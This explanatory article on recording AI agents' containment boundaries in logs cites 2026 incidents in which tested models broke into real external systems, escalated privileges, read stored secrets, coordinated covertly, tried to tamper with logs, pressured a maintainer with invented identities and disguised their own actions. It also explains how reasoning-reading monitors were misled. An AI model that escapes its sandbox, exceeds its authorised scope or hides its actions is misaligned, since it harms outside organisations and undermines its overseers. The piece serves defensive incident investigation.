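# Recording an AI agent's containment boundary in its logs: sandbox, network, files, credentials and rollback points

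## What surrounds an agent's tool call, and why the transcript does not show it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act: run commands, read and change files, use online services. Operators usually limit what the agent can reach by running it in an isolated environment, restricting its network connections, and choosing which files it can see and which passwords and keys it holds. These limits make up the agent's containment boundary. A boundary record is a log entry that describes part of that boundary, as configured, and the period when it applied. Most agent logs contain few such entries. They list what the agent did, but after a security incident investigators also need to know what it could have reached.

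### The model, the harness and the transcript

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that turns some of that text into action: it gives the model its instructions, picks out the model's requests to act, passes them to the computer and returns the results. Each such request is a tool call. (Other authors call the harness the runtime or the scaffolding.)

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness builds a prompt from the request, the earlier conversation, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a call to the weather tool.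 The harness runs the tool, adds the result to a running list of messages and sends the list back to the model, which can then call a tool to write the file. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps.

That list of messages is the core of the transcript, which records a run from the harness's side: prompts, any reasoning the model writes out, tool calls and results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that some runs have a handful of calls and others have thousands of steps. However long the run is, the harness sends each command as text and gets text back. The transcript shows what the command did in between only if the command printed it.

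### The layers around a call

Isolation determines which part of a machine the agent's code runs in. A sandbox is any environment that confines a program this way, whether through operating-system restrictions on one process, a container, or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an example of each: operating-system restrictions for the coding agent Claude Code, a container on Anthropic's servers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat, and a virtual machine for the desktop assistant Claude Cowork.

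Network rules determine which outside addresses the code can connect to. Outbound traffic, called egress, typically has to pass through a relay called a proxy, which checks each connection against a list of permitted destinations.

File access covers which folders the agent can see and what it may do in them. Cowork, for example, has modes for reading only, reading and writing, and reading and writing without deleting.

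Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens an agent uses to prove to another system that it may act there. A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. A key in a file the agent can read counts as one of its credentials, even if nobody meant to give the agent that key.

Rollback points are saved states to which an operator can restore files, a database or a whole machine. They determine how much of the agent's work the operator can undo, but they don't restrict what the agent can access.

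Instructions to the model do not belong on this list. Anthropic distinguishes prompts, classifiers and training, which affect what an agent tends to do, from the sandbox and network controls, which limit what it can do. Pirch and colleagues similarly observe that only the model applies the safety guidance some personal assistants keep in text files, and that later text in the conversation can override it.

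### One command on two machines

Suppose an agent preparing a report needs a charting library. It calls its command-line tool with an install command, and the tool returns a message that the installation succeeded. The transcript holds the command and the message, perhaps with a duration and an exit code.

Installing a package downloads code that somebody else wrote. Many package managers also run part of that code immediately, with the same rights as the process that requested the install. Those rights depend on the machine. On a developer's laptop without a sandbox, the process has the developer's rights. In a sealed virtual machine like the one Anthropic built for Cowork, it has the rights of a user on a simulated computer with little access to the real one.

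| Layer | Laptop holding cloud keys | Sealed virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None beyond the developer's own account | Separate operating-system kernel, file system and process list |
| Network | Anything the laptop can reach, often including company systems | Only destinations on the permitted list |
| Files | Everything the developer can open | The folders that the user or product has mounted |
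| Credentials | Cloud keys with the developer's rights, and any saved logins | A token for this session, which the operator can revoke separately |
| Rollback | Whatever backups the developer happens to keep | Discard the machine; the mounted folders need their own backup |

The transcript line can be identical in both cases, but the consequences differ if the package is hostile. The owner of the laptop then has to treat the cloud account as exposed, while the owner of the virtual machine has some folders to check and a token to revoke. The laptop case is realistic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 2026 a security company's scanner installed, as a matter of routine, a harmful package that a Claude model had published during a test, and that the company lost credentials through it.

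Many setups fall between the two columns. Claude Code's sandbox allows most reading, allows writing inside the working folder and blocks the network by default, so code may be able to read a key but have no connection to send it over. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also blocks the network by default and asks for approval before it runs a command that needs a connection. An install normally needs one, so a person or a rule must have opened the network for it, but the command and its output don't show whether that access covered one package registry or the whole internet. The boundary can also change within a run. According to Anthropic, a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, so two consecutive commands in a transcript may have run under different limits.

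### Declared boundary, configured boundary, effective reach

People often use "what the agent has access to" to mean three different things. The declared boundary is the access described in the prompt, the documents or a contract. The configured boundary is the access allowed by the settings loaded into the sandbox, proxy and identity systems. Effective reach is what the agent could actually access, including through other services and through flaws.

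The declared, configured and effective boundaries can differ in an ordinary setup. Suppose a company's prompt tells its agent that it has no internet access. The proxy blocks all outside connections except those to an internal server that stores copies of software packages, because installs would otherwise fail. When that server lacks a package, it fetches it from the public registry. The declared boundary therefore excludes everything outside the sandbox, the configured boundary includes one internal server, and the effective boundary includes any package that anyone has published on the public registry. Every component is working as intended, but different people wrote the prompt, the proxy rule and the server's settings, probably months apart. A transitive path is a route like this one, which reaches a forbidden system through a permitted one.

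Real cases of both gaps came to light in 2026. Anthropic told models under test that they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revisits this error. OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

Allowing an address can permit more than the person who allowed it intended. Cowork's proxy let traffic through to Anthropic's own API, which the product needed to work. The same address accepted file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account, and an outside party showed that a user's files could leave that way. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The company now suggests treating each allowed address as a grant of every function available there, and it changed the proxy to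 accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. A log of the original settings would have accurately listed the address as allowed, but would not have shown that files could be uploaded to other customers' accounts through it.

The settings can also make the agent's reach look wider than it was. A rule may permit access to a server that is switched off, or the agent may hold an expired token. An investigator who takes the settings literally will then spend extra time checking systems the agent could not reach, but will not miss any possible damage.

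The three also differ in how easy they are to record. The declared boundary is text, and if it is in the prompt, the transcript already contains it. The configured boundary exists as settings, which software can copy into a log during a run. No file contains the effective reach, so an investigator has to work it out from the settings, knowledge of the connected services and any flaws discovered since the run.

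### What the agent did and what it could have done

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a test machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. They examine what the agent could do and what it did in separate stages, using largely separate evidence. They use configuration files, permission settings, stored credentials and lists of tools to establish what it could do. Their evidence of what it did comes mainly from session transcripts and the logs of scheduled jobs.

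The transcript records an agent's tool calls but not what the code started by those calls does. An install command takes up one line, and the package's code can then open a hundred files without adding another. So even if no tool call opened the file with the cloud key, the key may still need replacing, because the transcript is only weak evidence that it stayed private. A file boundary that kept the key out of view is much stronger evidence, provided the boundary held.

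Once there is reason to suspect a call, the operator has to deal with everything it could have reached. Any credential the code could read needs replacing, because the cloud provider's access log may show that nobody has used the key so far but cannot show that nobody copied it. Machines and files the code could change need checking or rebuilding, and a rollback point from before the call can save the operator from searching for each change. The list of people to notify starts with those whose data or systems were within reach. Legal duties to notify vary, but somebody has to draw up this list in any case. The people on it may have noticed nothing, since the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July 2026 had not detected the intrusions themselves.

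A well-documented boundary also shortens these lists, because investigators can cross off whatever the agent could not reach. Without that documentation, a careful investigator has to assume the widest plausible reach or search the transcripts for signs of access, as Anthropic did with 141,006 test runs.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record format that stores under whose authority the agent acts and which documents entered the model's context. It deliberately omits documents the agent could have queried but didn't, on the principle of "retrieval provenance over availability provenance". This is sensible for explaining a decision, because a document that never reached the model cannot have influenced its answer. It is poorly suited to assessing damage, because code the agent started may have read a file whose contents never entered the model's context.

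### What ordinary agent logs contain

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring data, used by many software products. Its *Gen AI* list of log fields, which the project has since moved to a separate repository, includes the agent's name and version, the model, the messages in and out, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each tool call has fields for the tool's name, an identifier, the arguments and the result. Another field can hold the definitions of all the tools available to the agent. This field comes closest to recording what the agent could have done, but it would record that the agent had a command-line tool without recording what commands could access. The list has no field for the sandbox, the network policy, the files in view or the scope of a credential.

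Products follow much the same pattern. Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork events covering user prompts, model responses, API requests, tool usage and errors. OpenClaw stores each tool call's name, identifier and arguments, and a matching result entry with an error flag and a timestamp. For commands, it may also store the duration and exit code. A separate runtime log repeats the identifiers, which lets Gruber and Hilgert match the two sources and notice a call missing from one of them.

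*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods on ten criteria, one of which is whether the log records permissions, access scopes or execution privileges. It found that logs commonly keep inputs, outputs, timings and context, but keep permission information less consistently. The paper's explanation is that software can observe a call and its result directly, whereas someone has to deliberately expose the permissions and attach them to the action. If the original log lacks them, later analysis can only infer them. The three methods the paper singles out for keeping permission information deal with delegated authority, access attributes and agents' identities. None of the ten criteria is specifically about isolation or network rules.

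Most of the logging methods that Wang and colleagues compared work inside the agent's own software, close to the model's reasoning and far from the proxy or the operating system. A smaller group records traffic at those outer points, but usually with less information about which agent action caused it, and few methods combine the two. An outside record can also be falsely reassuring. Anthropic warns that once a manipulated tool result has led an agent to send data away, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

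In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask developers to keep several facts about each tool use that are relevant to the boundary, including how the agent gained access (with the user's credentials, the developer's or an account it created itself) and the tool's state before, during and after use. They expect the activity log to reveal much but not all of this. For instance, users may be the only ones who know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent.

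Some products log part of the boundary. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the events that Codex records include the sandbox and approval settings, along with the model and the conversation's identifier. Codex sends these events to an outside log only if the operator turns on the export. Even then, the sandbox setting doesn't show what a key inside the sandbox can do elsewhere.

When the log does not record the containment boundary, an investigator has to reconstruct it from other records. OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its configuration file, and Gruber and Hilgert suggest using the latest one from before the incident to approximate the settings at the time. The runtime log sometimes lists the tools available at the start of a run, but those entries are not explicitly linked to a session, so the investigator has to match them by time. OpenClaw also deletes log files older than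 24 hours.

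## What the 2026 incidents showed about missing boundary records

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that models they were testing had acted against real outside systems. All three were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack a practice target. They had transcripts of the runs, but they still had to work out afterwards what their agents had been able to reach. How much they had to search depended largely on whether anyone knew which connections had been open.

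### Anthropic: a network that both companies believed closed

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, so the models didn't have to break anything to get through the network boundary. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the misconfiguration until July.

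OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review its transcripts. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and identified three incidents the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude had broken into real systems in six of those runs, four of which involved the same organisation.

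That count was too low. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts in the first scan because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of connected runs that the scan had missed. One of them was a fourth incident, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems in January 2026. The earliest previously known incidents dated from April.

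Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training environments and subagent logs (subagents are helper agents started by another agent). It first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

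Finding the seven runs took two large searches and a chance discovery. The 9.2 million also show that a transcript's text is weak evidence of a connection. A web address can appear because the agent connected to it, because a manual mentioned it, or because it belonged to a fictional company. Code that the agent started could also have connected to the internet without leaving a trace in the transcript.

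### Would a record of the network setting have shortened the search?

If every run had carried one extra field recording whether outbound connections were allowed, Anthropic could have searched its database for all runs where the prompt ruled out internet access but the recorded setting permitted it. This search would not have required suspecting a particular environment. It would have returned connected runs in which the agent never used the connection, as well as the set that the first scan missed. Running it in January could have revealed the fault before the April incidents.

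A network-access field in the log is only reliable if its value comes from the component that enforces the rule, or from a test of what the environment can actually connect to. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. If an employee had filled in the field from the agreed specification, or software had copied it from the prompt, it would have read "no internet access" for the very runs that had it. An investigator who relied on the field would have skipped those runs. That is worse than having no field, because without one the investigator would know to search every run.

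A boundary record also has to cover the other machines the agent can get into. In one scenario, the evaluation's own container had direct internet access. More generally, Anthropic says the fault left "the machines that Claude accessed as part of the evaluation" connected. An exercise of this kind contains several computers, and an agent that gets into one can use its connections. A correct record of the agent's own sandbox could therefore miss an open connection on another machine.

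It is hard to tell from the published accounts how many of Irregular's scenarios had the fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue it discusses to a single evaluation scenario and mentions that several customers were affected. Anthropic reports a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. A dated record of the network setting for every run, shared between the two companies, would show how many scenarios were faulty. Irregular now plans to work with its customers to document each challenge's setup, assumptions and parameters, which would at least give both sides the same declared boundary.

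Some evidence already existed, and Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Its follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), adds that Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular counted incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so a sample would probably have missed them.

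Irregular also says monitoring failed because a model taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security tools flag most of its legitimate work. The harmful actions usually came hundreds of turns into a run. These points reasonably explain why behaviour is hard to judge from logs, but they apply less well to the destinations an agent connects to. If an environment is meant to have no internet access, any successful outside connection is a fault, whatever the agent was doing with it. The rule is less simple when some access is intended, and Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need it.

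Names in the logs could also be misleading. Irregular had invented a company name for one scenario without realising that it matched a real domain. The model's instructions contained both the name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. If a log recorded only the name, an attack on the real company would have looked like the assigned exercise. Logging the network address would have distinguished the two.

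The transcripts contained good evidence that the internet was real, but the models' reasoning obscured it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier conversation. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that also received the network setting from outside the transcript could have checked the reasoning against it, though Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

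Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation and to word network limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid even if a connection is open, whereas "You do not have internet access" is a factual claim, and if it is false, the error stays in the transcript for every later reader. Anthropic also found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations in its internal evaluations, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

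### OpenAI: no direct connection, and a service that had one

At OpenAI, a record of the network setting would have been accurate but would still have led investigators to the wrong conclusion. The company ran each agent in its own container, and the workloads involved had no direct internet access. The containers got their software packages from an internal service, a self-hosted copy of JFrog Artifactory, which could connect to the outside. Agents used flaws in that service to make it send requests for them, which gave them a transitive path past the network boundary.

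A copy of the container's network rules would have listed the package service as the permitted destination and the internet as blocked. An investigator would also have needed the service's own outbound rules to see the path through it to the internet, and a log of its connections to see that agents had used that path. Such traces evidently existed, because the table of events in OpenAI's technical report lists the first request relayed through the service to an arbitrary outside address at 18:24 UTC on 26 May. That was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

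The rules also differed between workloads. On 8 May an agent in a training run had no way to open the web links its task referred to. On 13 May an agent in another experiment could search the web through a cache that OpenAI had provided for that purpose. Internet access was a violation in the first run but part of the design in the second, so an investigator would need the setting for each run to tell whether access was allowed.

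Credentials were a second weakness. By design, many workloads shared one credential for the package service. OpenAI calls it a reader credential in one place, but agents could use it to leave files on the service without exploiting any flaw, and they exchanged messages through those files. A record of the credential's actual scope would have shown that it allowed more than fetching packages. Later, on 26 June, agents exploited a flaw to turn this access into administrator rights, which no list of the credential's permissions would have included.

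Sharing a credential also makes a service's log less useful. If every request arrives under the same identity, the log shows only that some workload sent it, and investigators need a network address, a time or a matching transcript to find out which. This mattered in an incident where roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart ended up communicating, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), which summarises outside researchers' findings.

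OpenAI's monitoring raised three relevant alerts before the company understood what had happened. The alerts led back to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

| Alert | What responders found and did | What else was true at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: scanning inside the research network | Traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a route into the network; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Agents had reached the internet through the service a month earlier and had gained administrator rights on it the day before |
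| 5 July: the package service had failed after heavy agent activity | Found an unauthorised account and signs of administrator-level compromise; took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service on 8 July, one day after evaluations resumed |
| 19 July: unusual identity-related requests linked to the package service | Connected them to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs within about six hours | The break-in at Hugging Face had taken place between 11 and 13 July, and nobody had yet linked it to OpenAI |

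Missing records do not explain why the responders first let the run continue. They already knew on 27 June that agents were using the package service as a route into the network. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the messages between agents. A list of everything the service could connect to might have made the danger clearer, but someone would still have had to act on it.

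The second response is a better argument for recording connections. Responders removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths they knew about. They could not block a flaw that nobody had discovered, and no copy of the settings would have revealed it. But the first outside page the agents reached on 8 July was a public bug-tracking page, which a package service has little reason to fetch. Checking the service's outbound connections against a list of package registries could have caught the request three days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

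OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would also have alerted the security team more than a day before that breach. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 is a reason not to rely on this method alone. OpenAI also reports that models sometimes tried to tamper with their message logs, but the attempts it observed did not affect the copies its monitors read.

By 19 July the agents' possible reach extended far beyond the package service. They had read 956 secrets (stored passwords, keys and similar credentials) from a management system, including those for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. It also cut off outbound network access for all workloads in that research environment, at least at first. Its new rules for high-risk workloads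 prohibit "direct or transitive Internet access", so a record of direct connections alone is no longer enough to show whether a run complied.

### How two companies found they were investigating the same incident

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion but did not know who was behind it. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could describe an autonomous system of agents but could not identify the model that powered it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

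The connection came from three identifiers. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders traced some of the activity to an account on an outside storage platform where agents had been leaving files. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. That made a link possible, though two separate attackers could have stolen the same credentials. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account.

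Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference and identifies the exchange about the credentials as the moment the company learned of its role. The discovery was fortunate, since each company held half of the evidence and they compared it because OpenAI was trying to get some keys revoked. If either company had not kept the credential's identity, the hostname or the account name, the match would have been weaker or taken longer.

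Hugging Face had detailed records of its half of the incident. Its detection system used language models to sort through security data and detected the intrusion by combining several signals. The company then ran AI agents over a log of the attacker's actions, which had more than 17,000 entries. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models would not process the attack data, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside its environment.

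On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covering the two ways in, the movement between systems and examples of the commands. An accompanying replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, puts the total at 17,613 logged actions between 9 and 13 July and groups them into about 6,280 clusters. For each stage, it shows how far the intruder had moved across system boundaries. The replay starts with the intruder confined to a third party's sandbox, two days before the date OpenAI's table gives for agents obtaining data from a Hugging Face production machine. The action log therefore seems to include activity beyond Hugging Face's own servers.

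A log like this lets investigators closely estimate what the intruder reached. Hugging Face could not use it to determine which boundary had failed at OpenAI or which evaluation had started the activity. To determine that, OpenAI needed its own transcripts and the logs and stored files of its package service. OpenAI preserved the storage when it took the compromised service offline on 5 July, two weeks before anyone knew that Hugging Face was involved.

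### The UK AI Security Institute: open internet by design

The agents in AISI's test were meant to have internet access, and the testers knew it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

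The virtual machines that isolated the agents from AISI's other systems held, and the agents did not try to break out of them. The network settings worked as configured. The failure was in the authorised scope, meaning the targets and actions that the operator has approved. AISI had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, but the configuration did not limit them to that purpose, and AISI had not specifically told them not to use the connection in other ways.

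A search for runs whose prompt ruled out internet access but whose settings allowed it would have found nothing here. A complete record of the configured boundary would have correctly shown an isolated machine with open internet access. An investigator could have seen from it straight away that the agents could reach any public website, which is useful for working out who might have been affected. But the record could not have been used to identify the 19 actions, because every connection they required was permitted. AISI had to identify them by comparing what the agents did with the purpose of the exercise.

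On 28 July, general traffic monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agents' out-of-scope behaviour had begun on 25 July. It was lucky that the traffic used Tor, because a connection to a code-hosting site would not look strange in a run with open internet access. The team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

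Finding out what had happened also took AISI much less work than it took Anthropic. AISI knew which evaluation to examine and that its agents had internet access, so it could go through all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers over the following hours and days. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AISI still had to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour, but its investigators did not first have to discover which runs had internet access.

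The transcripts were especially valuable because the agent had changed some of the outside evidence. After someone publicly questioned its proposed code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on a public website. A new run could therefore start in a fresh virtual machine and still gain access that its own settings did not list.

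AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and could resume most evaluation work. It had also decided that internet access must be justified by staff rather than granted by default. If staff write down which destinations a test needs and why, investigators can later compare the connection log with what was authorised.

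## Recording the sandbox or virtual machine

A sandbox profile is the full set of isolation settings under which an agent's code ran. Investigators use it to judge whether the code could have affected the host machine, which requires knowing the kind of isolation (such as the virtual machines that were not breached in AISI's incident) and which settings applied.

### Four kinds of isolation

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls memory, files, devices and the network. Programs request access to these through system calls. Types of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can still use.

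An operating-system sandbox restricts one process and any processes it starts. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandboxed code runs on the host's kernel and can read the host's files unless a rule blocks access. The log therefore needs to include the rules and the processes they covered. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, as do its hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points).

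A container gives a program its own file system, process list and network, but uses the host's kernel. The log needs to record the image (the packaged files the container starts from), the version of the software that runs the container, the user's privileges and anything the operator attached from the host.

A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles most of a container's system calls itself and passes only a limited set to the host. This makes flaws in the host's kernel harder to exploit, but the user-space kernel can have flaws too, so the log needs the versions of both kernels. The host kernel's version has to come from outside the sandbox, because gVisor shows programs inside it a Linux version number that isn't the host's.

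A small virtual machine, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, runs its own guest kernel on simulated hardware. Code inside it normally has to get past the software that simulates the hardware to reach the host. The log should record the guest's image and kernel, the virtual machine software, the host's kernel, and any shared folders or devices.

Operators often combine these layers. If a container blocks Codex's own sandbox, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests letting the container provide the isolation and running Codex in "danger-full-access" mode. Running Codex in the same mode directly on a laptop provides no isolation. A log of Codex's settings would look identical in both cases, so the profile has to include the outer layer too.

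Runs without isolation also need an explicit entry. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that runs with a developer's own privileges, leaks credentials and deletes a project's history, yet its log contains only tool calls that look legitimate. An agent's access controls may also offer little separation. Pirch and colleagues found that four personal assistants, including OpenClaw, enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. The profile should therefore record which component enforces each restriction.

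### The fields of a sandbox profile

| Field | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation type and version | The mechanism that actually started, its version and the processes it covered | What did the code have to get past to affect the host? |
| Host kernel version | The exact build running at the time, plus the guest's for a virtual machine | Did the kernel have a flaw that somebody discovered later? |
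| Image digest | The hash of the image at the start | What software was in the sandbox before the agent changed anything? |
| User and privileges | The account, its rights and any way to gain administrator rights | What could the code change inside the sandbox? |
| System-call filter | The full list of permitted and blocked calls | Could the code make the call that a particular flaw requires? |
| Devices and control sockets | Every device and local connection open to the sandbox | Could the code use a program outside the sandbox to act for it? |

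Network rules and mounted files need records of their own, which the profile can refer to.

**Isolation type and version.** Like the network setting, this entry should come from the running system, not a configuration file. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing or the platform does not support it (as on Windows outside its Linux subsystem), even when the file turns the sandbox on. Administrators can prevent it from starting in these cases. The version matters because the same configuration files can produce a different boundary after an update. Before version 2.1.285, a project's files could allow commands to leave the sandbox even if the user's own settings prohibited it.

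**Image digest.** People usually refer to images by a tag such as "python:3.12-bookworm". UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, from the documentation for its evaluation framework, Inspect, warns that this tag can point to a different image after the publisher releases an update. The log therefore needs the image's digest, a hash that identifies one exact image. Inspect can also copy in more files and run a setup script before the agent begins, and the digest doesn't cover these, so the log needs hashes of them too.

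**User and privileges.** An account name doesn't always show which privileges the code has. On Daytona, a cloud service that Inspect can also use to run its sandboxes, the default user is not root (the administrator account) but can run commands as root without a password, according to Meridian Labs. A log entry that read "not root" would be correct but misleading. UK AISI also advises against relying on a non-root account to contain a hostile model, because a capable model may gain root inside its container. This field therefore establishes only which privileges the code started with.

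**System-call filter.** On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox has an optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. The sandbox can start without the filter, so two machines that both log "bubblewrap" may have different boundaries. The difference is greater in Windows Subsystem for Linux, where a Unix socket also carries requests to launch Windows programs on the host.

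**Devices and control sockets.** A single device or socket listed here can undo the protection provided by the rest of the profile. Anthropic warns that access to the socket that controls Docker, a widely used container system, effectively gives access to the host. Devices are less serious, but an attached graphics card, for example, lets the code interact with a driver in the host's kernel.

### Storing the profile under its hash

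A full profile can take up several kilobytes, and some runs have thousands of tool calls. To save space, software can store the profile once and record only its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the contents, with each call. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. For 10,000 tool calls and an 8-kilobyte profile, full copies would take 80 megabytes and the hashes 640 kilobytes. Any change to the profile produces a different hash, and there is no known practical way to create two files with the same one.

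The logging software first fills in every default, so that the profile contains the values that applied and not just those somebody typed. It leaves out values that differ in every run, such as the start time, because they would give each run a new hash. It then sorts the fields, removes unnecessary spaces, computes the hash and stores the profile if it is new. An invented example, with shortened hashes and added line breaks, could look like this:

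```
profile 4be1...c07d
{"devices":[],"filter":"a93f...11e2",
 "host_kernel":"6.8.0-58-generic","image":"77d0...5b9a",
 "isolation":"container","runtime":"runc 1.2.6",
 "sockets":[],"user":{"admin":false,"id":1000}}

14:02:10  run 318  start    profile 4be1...c07d
14:07:55  run 318  call 42  profile 4be1...c07d
14:09:31  run 318  call 43  profile none (host), rule 7
```

A name such as "restricted" can't replace the hash, because someone can change the settings and keep the name. Codex's named profiles are sets of values in an editable file. Even its built-in "workspace-write" mode varies between installations. By default, it allows writing in the current project and temporary folders, but OpenAI (2026) describes an internal setup that adds each user's whole development folder, which can cover every project a developer has. Some Daytona snapshot names include only the processor count, memory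 and graphics card count. The name is still worth logging next to the hash, because people will search for it.

Claude Code can already log a hash of this kind for part of its configuration. According to Anthropic, it has been able to export a SHA-256 hash of the managed settings, which an organisation's administrators impose, since version 2.1.274. Developers can still add some settings, including commands that run outside the sandbox, so two machines with the same hash may have different sandboxes. The organisation also has to keep the original settings, because Claude Code redacts most of the text values it exports. Without them, an investigator could see that two machines had the same policy but not what it was. Anthropic leaves the hash off by default because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses, which is a good reason to keep passwords and keys out of a profile.

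The log should also record when the policy behind each hash was active. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a history of policy revisions in OpenShell, the company's self-hosted sandbox software for agents. An operator can list the revisions that were active during a session and when each one loaded, then compare the hash of the full policy with that of the organisation's own copy.

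### Exceptions and changes during a run

When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. Depending on the settings, a person or a second model reviews the request, or the command runs without review. An existing rule that allows the command also allows it to run outside the sandbox.

The parameter appears in exported logs if the operator turns on detailed tool logging, but it records only a request to run a command outside the sandbox. If an administrator has disabled these retries, Claude Code ignores the parameter, so a command marked as leaving the sandbox may have run inside it. A command on the operator's exclusion list can also run outside the sandbox without the parameter. An investigator therefore needs the exclusion list from that time and the exact text of the command, because an excluded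 command stays in the sandbox if the same call also contains a command that is not on the list. It would be simpler for the program that starts each command to log whether it applied the sandbox.

OpenAI's internal rules let Codex run common harmless commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as viewing code changes on GitHub or reading logs from the company's servers. These commands are probably low-risk, but the sandbox mode logged for the session doesn't apply to them.

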